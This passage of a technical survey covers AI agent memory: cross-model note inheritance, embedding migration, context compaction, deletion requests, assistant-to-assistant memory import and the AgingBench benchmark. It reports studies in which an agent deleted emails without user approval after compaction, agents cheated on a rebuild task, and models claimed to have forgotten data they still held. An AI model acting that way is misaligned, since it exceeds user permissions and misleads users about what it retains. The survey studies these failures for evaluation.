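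This explanation fits the missing calls, but agents may also skip checks when they have no history. Running the same tasks without the earlier sessions would show how much the history contributes. The success rule is also strict. Gemma's replies were satisfactory in 96% of cases and the final database state was correct in 85.5%, so some runs may have failed because the agent skipped a check, even though skipping it did no harm that time. That strictness is reasonable for a booking or a payment, because skipping the check will cause an error when the membership really has expired. Merin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't always behave like real ones.

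### Which memory operations the tests exercise

*Harness the Memory* rates seven tests by the demands they place on a memory. Three come from MemoryAgentBench, and the LongMemEval row refers to MemoryAgentBench's version of that test, which has histories of about 355,000 tokens. BigCodeBench-Hard consists of programming tasks. "Main" marks a demand that a test directly targets, and "partly" marks one that it involves only to a limited extent.

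| Test | Writing during the task | Updating facts | Resolving contradictions | Integrating long content | Time | Earlier sessions | Past failures | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Partly | No | No | Partly | Main | Main | No | No |
| LongMemEval | Partly | Main | Partly | Partly | Main | Main | No | Partly |
| MemoryAgentBench: understanding | Partly | No | No | Main | No | Partly | No | No |
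| MemoryAgentBench: learning | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| MemoryAgentBench: selective forgetting | Partly | Main | Main | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| ALFWorld | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Main | Main | No |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Main | No |

No test is marked "main" in the column for writing during the task. In the five question-based tests, the system stores the entire history before it receives any questions, so it never has to answer from a partial memory and then add to it. For the two action-based tests, the researchers filled the memory beforehand with examples from other runs.

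Even the selective forgetting test rates only "partly" for forgetting, because a system can pass by using the newer of two facts without removing the older one. This is harmless for a changed address, where keeping the old value may even help, but it is a poor substitute for deletion when a user has asked the assistant to forget something private.

Other benchmarks fill some of these gaps. MEME tests deletion on request, and MemoryArena makes later sessions depend on the agent's own earlier work. *MemOps* (2026) finds that most models perform memory operations less accurately in long conversations than when the relevant passages are next to each other. AgingBench, from Zhu and colleagues' study, includes chains of repeatedly revised values. But none of the seven tests in the table gives an agent credit for finding a mistake in its own notes and correcting it before a user runs into it.

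## Upgrades, migrations and other changes to a running agent

A developer who plans to replace one model with another can run RULER on both and see which reads long texts better. The scores don't show what the replacement does to an agent that is already running. RULER gives both models the same original text $C$, and neither inherits anything from the other. In an agent, the new model has to answer from a memory that the old model wrote:

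$$a = f_{\text{new}}(R(M_{\text{old}}, q),\ q)$$

A benchmark that starts afresh with each item has no earlier memory for an upgrade, migration or other change to damage. LoCoMo and LongMemEval do involve a memory, but testers normally use the same unchanged system to build it and to answer questions from it.

### Lifecycle events and the steps they affect

The dinner assistant could go through any of these changes between March and June:

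| Event | Example | Step of memory affected |
|---|---|---|
| New reader | A newer model books the dinner from the old notes | Use |
| New writer | From May on, a different model writes the notes | Writing |
| New embedding model | The developer replaces the model that turns notes and requests into embeddings | Retrieval |
| Compaction | An engineer condenses a year of notes into one page | Storage |
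| Flush | An administrator wipes all notes older than 90 days | Storage |
| Migration | The company moves the notes to another database or product | Storage, often retrieval too |
| Revised prompt | A new instruction tells the writer to record only work matters | Writing, or use if the prompt is the reader's |

One upgrade often combines several of these changes. An agent's main model may be both reader and writer, so replacing it changes two steps at once. The effects can also appear late, because a new writer doesn't change old notes until it next condenses them. AgingBench covers one of these changes by replacing the model partway through a series of sessions.

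### When a model inherits another model's notes

In their September 2026 study, Goyal and Ray changed one part of a memory system at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. They used 48 synthetic histories, each with 160 questions about plain facts, changes over time, contradictions, alternative names and relations that take several steps to work out. The answers were random codes that a program could check exactly. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a long context window, took turns as writer and reader. Every history fit into both models' windows.

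Their main measure is the share of performance that remains when model $B$ reads a memory written by model $A$:

$$\text{RPAS}(A \rightarrow B)=\frac{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with } A\text{'s memory} - c}{\text{accuracy of } B \text{ with its own memory} - c}$$

Here $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is practically zero for random codes. Qwen scored 47.19% with its own notes and 33.91% with Llama's, so the ratio is 0.3391/0.4719, or about 0.72. Llama scored 37.62% with its own notes and 47.53% with Qwen's, so its ratio is 0.4753/0.3762, or about 1.26.

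| Memory format | Llama, own memory | Llama, Qwen's memory | Qwen, own memory | Qwen, Llama's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Knowledge graph with a fixed schema | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full transcript | 71.2% | – | 91.1% | – |
| Transcript in chunks, with search | 53.5% | – | 56.5% | – |

The last two rows have no inherited score because no model writes those stores.

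Inheriting the other model's notes raised Llama's accuracy by 9.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 13.3. Accuracy depended mostly on which model wrote the notes. Both models got about 47% right with Qwen's notes, but with Llama's notes, Llama got 38% and Qwen 34%. In an earlier calibration run, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence the questions needed and Llama's kept 64.5%, though Llama's took up slightly more space. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style didn't help, so missing content seems to explain the gap better than unfamiliar wording.

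If a developer had upgraded this agent from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes, accuracy would have fallen from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen was 20 points better at answering from the full transcript. Answering from the full transcript is essentially a long-context test, so a developer who relied on that result would have expected the upgrade to improve accuracy.

Goyal and Ray also traced where points were lost by giving the reader the correct stored item, and then the original event. With notes, the models fell an average of 58.4 points short of a perfect score, and the writing step accounted for 46.7 of those. With chunks and search, they fell 45.0 points short, and retrieval accounted for 36.4. Reading accounted for about 8 points in both cases, including any points lost because the questions themselves were difficult.

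Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four hypotheses, each predicting an effect of more than five points. Two failed. These were that notes lose performance when the writer and reader differ, and that notes lose more than the knowledge graph does. Both estimates were about −1.5 points, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. The planned calculation averaged the two directions of change, so a loss of about 28% for Qwen and a gain of about 26% for Llama cancelled out. A real upgrade goes in one direction, so a developer needs the figure for that direction. The other two hypotheses, which concern search indexes and repairs, held up.

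The knowledge graph's stability is less impressive than it looks. Goyal and Ray took its schema from the event fields of their own scripted histories, so every fact had a place in it. They warn that the result doesn't show that knowledge graphs are portable in general. The study also covers only one pair of models, both under 10 billion parameters, and scripted histories are much tidier than real conversations.

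Newer models seem to use each other's notes more easily. Fu and colleagues tested three writers and four readers, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on LoCoMo and found that readers could use another model's notes without rebuilding them. Luna's notes gave the best overall accuracy with most readers, which again suggests that the writer's quality matters more than whether writer and reader match. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) trains two extra models to adapt stored memory to whichever model will read it. That could help with wording, but not with missing content.

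Goyal and Ray also tried a shorter check for developers that uses 20 of the 160 questions. Its estimate of accuracy on the other 140 was off by about ten points on average. They recommend using it to reject obviously bad upgrades, but running the full set before approving any upgrade.

### Half-migrated search indexes

Two embedding models turn the same sentence into different lists of numbers, so a search works properly only if one model produced all the embeddings. Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model, bge-large-en, from version 1.0 to 1.5. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index, 47.5% when half the chunks had been re-embedded, and 54.5% when all of them had.

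The developer gets no warning of this loss, because both versions produce 1,024 numbers per chunk and the database accepts the mixture. The two versions' embeddings were also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction), so unrelated models would probably mix worse. Checking the size would miss other upgrades too. According to Google's *Embeddings* documentation, its current embedding model and the previous one both produce 3,072 numbers by default. The current model also takes its task instruction as part of the text, and developers have to use matching formats for documents and queries. Editing the prompt could therefore weaken the search even if the model stays the same.

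The standard way to avoid mixing embeddings from the old and new models is to build a complete second index while the old one keeps serving, test it, and then switch. With hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of computing on specialised chips. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes translating each new query into the old model's embedding space, so the old index can stay in use. This method reached 95–99% of the recall of a full re-embedding, where recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds.

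*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a score has to be compared with the old model's. In one of its tests, an upgrade raised recall from 83.4% to 88.1%. The old model already had 94.7% of the new one's recall, so translating queries makes the search worse than not upgrading if it achieves less than that. The best of five translation methods reached 64%. Across the paper's other text and code collections, translation beat the old model only for upgrades within one family of embedding models, and by a negligible margin. Vejendla used different models and data, so the two sets of figures don't directly contradict each other, but even 95% would barely have improved on the old model in this test.

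Zhao and colleagues had more success with a method in which the old index supplies candidates and the new model re-embeds and ranks them. It came within 0.3 points of the new model's recall after re-embedding 26% of the documents. The remaining documents still had to be re-embedded before the old index could be retired, so the method spreads the work out without reducing it. The cost hardly matters for one user's memory, since Goyal and Ray re-embedded a whole history for about 1.3 cents.

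### Repairing a memory after the change

A developer who finds that an upgrade has made the agent perform worse can try to repair its memory store. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if the new model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it would have had with a memory built for it from the start.

| Repair | Llama to Qwen | Qwen to Llama | Median cost when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
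| Rewrite the notes, using only the notes | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | – |
| Rebuild the notes from the original history | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 | $0.76 |
| Re-embed all chunks | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the knowledge graph | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | About $0 |

Rewriting the notes failed in both directions at all three budgets. When Qwen took over from Llama, it failed because a rewrite can't restore facts that the old notes omit. When Llama took over from Qwen, rewriting seems to have damaged good notes. Llama already did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so on average it would have met the target with the notes unchanged. In a separate test, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites.

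The original history made recovery possible, but only for Qwen. Llama always reached its output limit before finishing, so its result of zero may reflect the limit more than its ability. Averaged over both directions and all budgets, accuracy was 8.9 points higher after repairs with the original history than after repairs without it. Goyal and Ray advise keeping an encrypted copy of the source where policy allows, with limited access and a schedule for deleting it.

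### Compaction during a long task

Coding and research agents often fill their context window before they finish a task. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI use. When the conversation passes a set length, the software has the model summarize it, then replaces the history with the summary. An engineer who condenses a whole memory store may well use the same method, so any information it loses matters there too.

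Summaries grow much more slowly than the text they replace. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026), four open models summarised conversations of different lengths. The summaries averaged 981 tokens for conversations of about 2,000 tokens (48% of the original) and 3,015 tokens for conversations of about 98,000 (3%). Asking for a very detailed summary made little difference. When Cim and colleagues repeated the same request ten times, the summaries differed more from each other when the conversation was longer, so an agent might keep a user's allergy in one run and lose it in the next.

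*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what this does to an agent's work, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the history to 10% of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the highest rate of the twelve. Some failed agents repeated finished work until they ran out of actions, while others stopped too early because the summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

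| Point at which the history was compressed | Web search tasks completed | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's work is saved in files that it can reread after compaction, but a search agent's findings exist only in the conversation. Even without a summary, coding agents that continued from the saved files at the 75% point finished 71.9% of their tasks.

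These figures probably overstate the harm compaction does in practice. The agent was allowed only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so an unlucky detour could make it fail even with a perfect summary. The coding histories also averaged just 8,800 tokens, which is far too short for most agents to compact.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents much longer tasks and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On one benchmark, in which agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

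Summaries also lost rules that the agents were supposed to follow, which the task scores did not show. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: it may not copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Part of that increase may come from a changing mix of runs, since only runs with many compactions have a tenth summary. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Salle and colleagues don't attribute cheating to the lost rules, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before their first compaction.

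They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries dropped 19% of these requirements, including 6% of the requested features, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the instructions not to do or touch something. An agent can often infer a requested feature from half-finished code, but not that the user told it to leave a folder alone.

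In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the agent sometimes ignored the instruction even when it was in its context.

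In a larger test, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues inserted most instructions once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated text, and tested mainly small open models. More than a third of the requirements in the real sessions were features, which summaries rarely lose. The loss also seems fairly easy to prevent, since over 90% of the user's instructions survived when a separate program collected them and attached them to the summary.

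### Deleting stored data

Unlike compaction, which loses information the agent should keep, deletion risks leaving information in place. The memory systems tested on MEME mostly failed its deletion task, and three studies from October 2026 examine why.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or everything about the user's health. Each conversation has a second version without the request, so a system gets no credit for forgetting a fact it never stored. No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Under this very strict standard, a system must pass every question about the deleted fact, including attempts to trick it into revealing the answer, and must still recall three unrelated facts.

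The separate scores are more informative. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 had forgotten the fact it was asked to forget in 8.5% of the direct questions. LangMem, another memory system, did so in 37.9%, but it answered only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts correctly, partly because it had stored less to begin with. Some systems cannot delete anything in response to a message, so they store "please forget my address" as another message alongside the address.

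Deleting the right record may not be enough either. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) removed a message containing a secret code but left a summary made from it. When asked, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revealed the code in about two thirds of cases, and never in matching cases where it hadn't received the code. This is unsurprising, since the summary repeated the message word for word. More usefully, the system had recorded which messages each summary came from, and the model stopped revealing the code once the affected summaries were removed or rebuilt. An administrator who deletes old records needs the same kind of list of which summaries came from them.

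A deleted fact can sometimes be inferred from other records, even when no copy of it remains. If a user deletes the message that names a secret business partner, a contract may still name a firm, a filing may name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking may name the owner's spouse. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets with trails of this kind. After they deleted every message that stated a secret outright, a model could still work out 85–99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. When a model chose ten further messages to delete for each secret, 39–76% remained recoverable.

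These are worst-case figures, because the test gives the model all the surviving evidence. With one system's ordinary search, the share was 57–60% after the first deletion and about 10% after the second. But a user who asks the assistant whether it has forgotten will get too reassuring an answer. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) likewise found that models could claim to have forgotten information that was still there.

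Deletion also conflicts with the advice to keep original histories for repairs. If a user asks to have a fact deleted and it is removed from the notes but not from the archived transcripts, the next rebuild of the notes from those transcripts will put it back.

### Moving memory from one assistant to another

Users also go through a migration when they change assistants. In *Switch to Claude without starting over*, Anthropic promises that Claude "picks up right where you left off" after one copy and paste.

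Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes how to move memories from another assistant. The user gives the old assistant a prompt that asks it to list everything it has stored about her, in her own words where possible, and pastes the reply into Claude. Claude extracts what it considers key information and saves it as separate entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in the imported memories. Claude may also drop personal details unrelated to work, such as a shellfish allergy, because its memory focuses on work.

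In Goyal and Ray's terms, this import is close to rewriting notes from notes, the repair that never reached their target. Their models were much weaker than today's, so the failure rate may not carry over, but the new assistant still won't receive any fact that the old one leaves out of its list. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes an alternative for Gemini. The user downloads her full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the file, which can take up to a day. Gemini can then work from the original conversations, including remarks that the old assistant never noted.

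Developers who move an agent between software frameworks can't import its memory automatically. According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), they have to rewrite the memory code or translate a collection of improvised files and prompts. Someone who uses several coding agents on one project may already have the project's conventions scattered across the tools' separate memories.

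After an import, Claude offers the user a ready-made question: "I updated my memory. What did you learn about me?" The reply can show her what was imported, but to find what is missing, she has to compare the reply with the old assistant's list or remember the missing detail, such as an allergy she once mentioned.

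## How AgingBench measures decline over many sessions

An agent's memory can pass a check after an upgrade or import and still lose facts over the following months. To detect this gradual loss, a tester has to repeat the same questions as sessions accumulate. Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to do this. It combines separate sessions, facts that depend on each other across sessions, and one lifecycle event: replacing the model that writes the memory.

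### How the program builds a history

A program generates histories, called timelines, for six kinds of user, including a machine-learning researcher, a project manager and someone who wants help with budgets and diet. The everyday chat comes from LongMemEval's conversations, adapted so that the user reveals no personal details that could answer a test question. The program then inserts short exchanges containing the facts needed to answer the test questions. The memory system receives the sessions in date order, with nothing to mark the inserted exchanges.

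The inserted statements form a graph whose links record which value replaces another, which facts combine into one answer, and which entries are easy to confuse. The examples below come from one 200-session timeline.

| Part of the graph | What the user mentions | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact with competing entries | Her library number is 46912; later, her uncle's is 98723 and her cousin's is 55834 | What is her library number? | 46912 at every checkpoint |
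| Revised value | 40 coworking spaces, one after another | Which one does she use now? | ZenCubicle at session 8, WhimsyHaven at 100, OrbitHaven at 200 |
| Chain of facts | Her budget app is Fintrac; Zenthix developed Fintrac; Zenthix is based in Noveria City | Where is the app's developer based? | Noveria City |
| Count | Six vendors at a festival, and others that were considered but not hired | How many vendors took part? | 6 |

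The program computes each answer from the graph, so nobody has to label the conversations. For the coworking space, it takes the last version stated before the checkpoint. Every timeline also includes values that never change, such as the name of the user's nutritionist. If an agent still names the nutritionist correctly but gets the coworking space wrong, the revisions are a more likely cause than the length of the history.

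A 50-session timeline has about 122,000 tokens and a 200-session one about 444,000. The main experiments use 50 sessions, with questions at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. The user states all the facts in the first eight sessions, and later sessions add similar details about other people. Zhu and colleagues packed the competing content of a 200-session history into these 50 sessions, so agents in ordinary use would probably decline more slowly per session.

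With the whole history in its context window, GPT-6 Sol answered 99.0% of the questions correctly across every checkpoint in all 116 of the 50-session timelines, so these timelines would hardly distinguish the leading models as a long-context benchmark. A separate audit, also by GPT-6 Sol, flagged 3.7% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

### Four measures of loss

AgingBench measures four kinds of decline separately. In the formulas, $F$ is the set of sampled facts, eight per timeline, and $m_f(c)$ is 1 if the correct value of fact $f$ is in the memory at session $c$ and 0 otherwise.

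The compression loss is the share of facts missing from the memory at the last checkpoint:

$$L_{\text{missing}}=1-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}m_f(50)$$

It includes facts the writer never saved and facts it saved but later removed or rewrote.

The interference loss is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still stored:

$$L_{\text{similar}}=A(8)-A(50)$$

$A(c)$ is the share of questions answered correctly, counting only questions about facts whose value is in the memory at session $c$. The facts that remain in memory at session 50 may be easier or harder than those stored at session 8, so this measure is less reliable for a system that has lost most of its facts.

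The revision loss is the share of revised values for which the agent gives a stale answer. With $V$ as the set of revised values, and $s_v$ equal to 1 if the agent names a version other than the current one at session 50, it is

$$L_{\text{stale}}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}s_v$$

The answer "unknown" is wrong but not stale, so an agent whose memory has lost every version of a value can still do well on this measure.

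The maintenance loss measures the effect of the lifecycle event. At session 30, a different model takes over the writing and inherits the store, while the old model continues to answer the questions. A paired run of the same timeline keeps the old writer throughout. If $F_8$ is the set of facts stored at session 8, the loss is

$$L_{\text{event}}=\frac{1}{|F_8|}\sum_{f\in F_8}\left(m_f^{\text{same}}(50)-m_f^{\text{replaced}}(50)\right)$$

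In a constructed example, the memory holds eight facts at session 8. At session 50, six remain if the writer stays the same and four remain if it is replaced, so the loss due to the replacement is 2/8, or 25%. Comparing sessions 8 and 50 using only the run with the new writer would attribute all four missing facts to the replacement, although two would have disappeared anyway.

### Finding the step that failed

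Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions to find out whether writing, retrieval or use went wrong:

- Normal run: the agent writes, searches and answers as usual.
- Perfect retrieval: the model receives every item in the agent's own store that contains the right value or a competing one.
- Perfect evidence: the model receives the original exchanges that state those values, whatever the agent stored.

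With accuracies $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ in these conditions, the errors divide into

$$\text{retrieval}=A_2-A_1\qquad \text{writing}=A_3-A_2\qquad \text{use}=1-A_3$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent answers 55 of 100 questions correctly in the normal run, 70 with perfect retrieval and 96 with perfect evidence. Retrieval accounts for 15 of its 45 errors, writing for 26 and use for 4, so a better search engine alone would leave most of the errors in place.

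Some systems put their whole memory, such as a summary, into the prompt, so they have no retrieval step to replace. For these systems, Zhu and colleagues check whether the memory text contained the right value. They count a writing error if the value was missing and a reading error if it was there but the model failed to use it.

In one AgingBench question, a user says that her budget app is called PennyTrack and that it works with ZephyrBank. Much later, she mentions that Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank her own app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank.

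Three of the six, including a plain search over the original messages, gave the right answer with perfect retrieval. The plain search had returned the sentences about both banks but not the message identifying whose app CoinWatch is. Mem0 had stored the name PennyTrack without anything linking it to ZephyrBank, so perfect retrieval didn't help, and the model needed the original messages.

The three conditions understate errors of use because they supply the perfect evidence without the other material a real memory would return. At session 50, models given only this evidence failed on 2–3% of questions. Zhu and colleagues then mixed the same evidence into the material each model had received in the normal run. The failure rate stayed at 2% for the plain search but rose to 14% for one summary-based system and 20% for Mem0. A developer relying on the standard conditions would therefore underestimate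 the reader's share of Mem0's errors.

### Results for ten memory systems

The table gives the four losses in percent, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was both writer and reader, except in the last column, where the older GPT-4o-mini replaced it as writer at session 30.

| System | What it keeps | Facts missing | Accuracy lost to similar entries | Stale answers | Facts lost to new writer |
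|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Original messages, with a search | 0 | 37 | 54 | – |
| HippoRAG 2 | Original messages and a graph of names | 0 | 27 | 59 | 0 |
| A-Mem | A linked note for every message | 0 | 36 | 74 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Messages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| LightMem | Facts extracted from shortened messages | 1 | 23 | 52 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | Extracted facts, with a planned search | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
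| Mem0 | Extracted facts, which it can update or delete | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating | The latest session, and a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

At session 50, Naive RAG still has every fact but often retrieves the wrong person's details or an old version. Consolidating has lost 97% of the facts, yet its stale-answer rate of 4% is the lowest in the table. A comparison based only on stale answers would therefore rank Consolidating first.

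SimpleMem kept all the facts and mostly found the right ones. Its model extracts facts from the conversation, then plans its searches and checks the results. These steps seem to require a capable model, since SimpleMem's stale answers rose from 9% to 43% with GPT-4o-mini as writer and reader.

Summarize and Consolidating had to keep their summaries to about 2% of the length of the history, while the notebook's instructions set no limit. The software also cut off the end of any summary that was still too long after a second attempt. In one timeline, the user's favourite cosmetics brand appeared 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 and 93% at session 30, as new material pushed it down. By session 35 it was gone, and every summary since session 30 had been cut at the end. Some of Summarize's missing facts may therefore be due more to this cutoff than to what the model left out.

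These averages come from 18 timelines, three for each kind of user, and each timeline has only three revised values. Naive RAG's 54% rate of stale answers has a standard deviation of 36 points between timelines. Many timelines also share the same everyday conversations, so they are not fully independent. The difference between Naive RAG and SimpleMem is large enough to be credible despite these limits, but a five-point difference may be due to chance. Larger runs would be affordable, since testing one system with one model on all 18 timelines cost between about $1 and $18 in model fees.

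### Decline from session 8 to session 50

Each score in the next table is the share of fact questions answered correctly, at session 8 and then at session 50.

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Naive RAG | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Self-managed notebook | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
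| Consolidating | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

With Claude Haiku 5.5, Consolidating was six points behind the notebook at session 8 and 84 points behind by session 50, so a test that stopped at session 8 would have missed most of the gap.

Stronger models almost eliminated the decline for the full history and the notebook but helped Naive RAG much less. Naive RAG's accuracy at session 50 was 58% with GPT-4o-mini and 62% with Luna, although Luna could answer 94% when it read the full history. One would expect this pattern if search is the main problem. A high long-context score would predict Luna's result with the full history but not with Naive RAG.

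The repeated checkpoints also show when an agent loses a fact. In the cosmetics timeline, GPT-4o-mini's notebook described the user's favourite brand as a store. The agent still named the brand correctly at session 8. By session 12, the user had mentioned a neighbour's cosmetics brand, and the agent gave that name instead, though the correct one was still in its notes. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. Testing only at session 50 would show that the brand was missing, but not that the agent had started getting it wrong by session 12.

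### Replacing the writer at session 30

Changing the writer had little effect on systems that keep messages or extracted facts as separate entries, because they rarely remove what they have stored. It had a larger effect on the notebook and the summary, which the writer can rewrite after every session. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Luna, the notebook lost another 18% of the facts it had held at session 8, and the summary lost another 24%.

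The opposite replacement, from GPT-4o-mini to Luna, helped. The event loss was −21%, so the notebook kept more of the original facts than it would have if GPT-4o-mini had continued to maintain it. Luna couldn't recover anything that GPT-4o-mini had already deleted, but it deleted less from then on. The upgrade made almost no difference to Summarize, at −3%.

The notebook's −21% had a standard deviation of 30 points over 18 timelines, so its standard error is about 7 points. The benefit is therefore probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Summarize's 24% is less certain, with a standard error of about 12 points.

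The event loss covers only facts stated in the first eight sessions, long before the replacement. It measures whether a new writer preserves an inherited memory, not how well that writer records new facts. It also counts a fact as kept if the value is anywhere in the store, even if the agent can no longer find it. Goyal and Ray's study of inherited notes replaced the reader instead of the writer.

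The main results cover only one lifecycle event, replacing the writer. In an earlier version of the study, Zhu and colleagues also wiped, recondensed and migrated memories, but most of its runs had only 8 to 12 sessions. They leave wiping and migrating the longer histories for future work.

### Values the agent has to work out

Some questions about a revised value have no answer stated in any one session. To say how many coworking spaces the user has had, the agent needs every change. Zhu and colleagues tested such questions on 200-session timelines and varied the number of versions. GPT-6 Luna answered from Naive RAG or from the full history:

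| Versions | RAG: current | RAG: previous | RAG: how many | Full history: current | Full history: previous | Full history: how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 69% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 46% | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 0% | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 0% | 83% | 64% | 6% |

Naive RAG does well on current values until a value has more versions than one search returns (ten messages in the published example). Given the full history, Luna still found the current value in 83% of cases at 30 versions, but it could almost never count the versions. Accuracy on values that never changed stayed at 96–100%, so neither the length of the history nor the age of the facts explains the decline.

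The full-history results come from only 12 timelines. Luna also used little reasoning, so a model that reasoned longer or counted with code might do better. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such values in a structured form that the system updates after each change. Software could then add one to a counter each time instead of rereading the history.

Most AgingBench questions ask for a name or a number, which makes them easy to score but unlike much of what users want. Some questions are therefore also written as tasks. For example, instead of asking who her nutritionist is, the user asks for an email to the nutritionist about her meal plan. The reply counts as correct only if it contains the nutritionist's name, so a placeholder such as "[name]" fails.

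Accuracy drops when a question becomes a task. The wording can't be the whole reason, because Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that a model completed correctly when given the relevant messages. A question specifies what to look up, but the email task requires the agent to infer that it needs a name, and a search for meal plans and snacks may not return that name.

### The survey of other benchmarks

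Zhu and colleagues compared AgingBench with 12 earlier benchmarks and memory systems. These are their ratings for the ones most relevant here:

| Benchmark | Program can extend it | Several sessions | Dependencies between sessions | Lifecycle events | Decline curves | Locates failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| LongBench v2 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
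| LongMemEval | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| LoCoMo | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| MemoryArena | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| AMemGym | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | By questioning the assistant |
| AgingBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By replacing steps |

RULER and LongBench v2 differ in only one column. RULER also has scores at six lengths, but the survey doesn't count these as a decline curve, because a decline curve has to follow the same knowledge as the history grows, and RULER uses different texts at each length.

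The columns are features that AgingBench was designed to have, so its perfect row is expected. Other columns, such as real conversations or tasks with several actions, would have favoured other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues add that the ratings reflect what each benchmark emphasises, and that a "no" doesn't rule out adding the feature.

They also write that, to their knowledge, none of the surveyed benchmarks injects lifecycle events as a controlled condition. The ratings support this for the 12 benchmarks on the list, but other work from 2026 does inject them, including the upgrade tests by Goyal and Ray.

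*RPMem* (2026) comes closest to AgingBench's event, using PERMA, one of the surveyed benchmarks. Its memory system stores past sessions as numerical parameters instead of text. Halfway through each history, the researchers replaced the model that answers the user, kept the accumulated memory, and continued to add new sessions with the old update rules. After a change from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to an eight-billion one, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 91.4% when the update rules had been trained for the new model from the start. In the other direction, the figures were 76.0% and 86.0%. The memory remained usable after the replacement, but accuracy was six to ten points lower with the old update rules.

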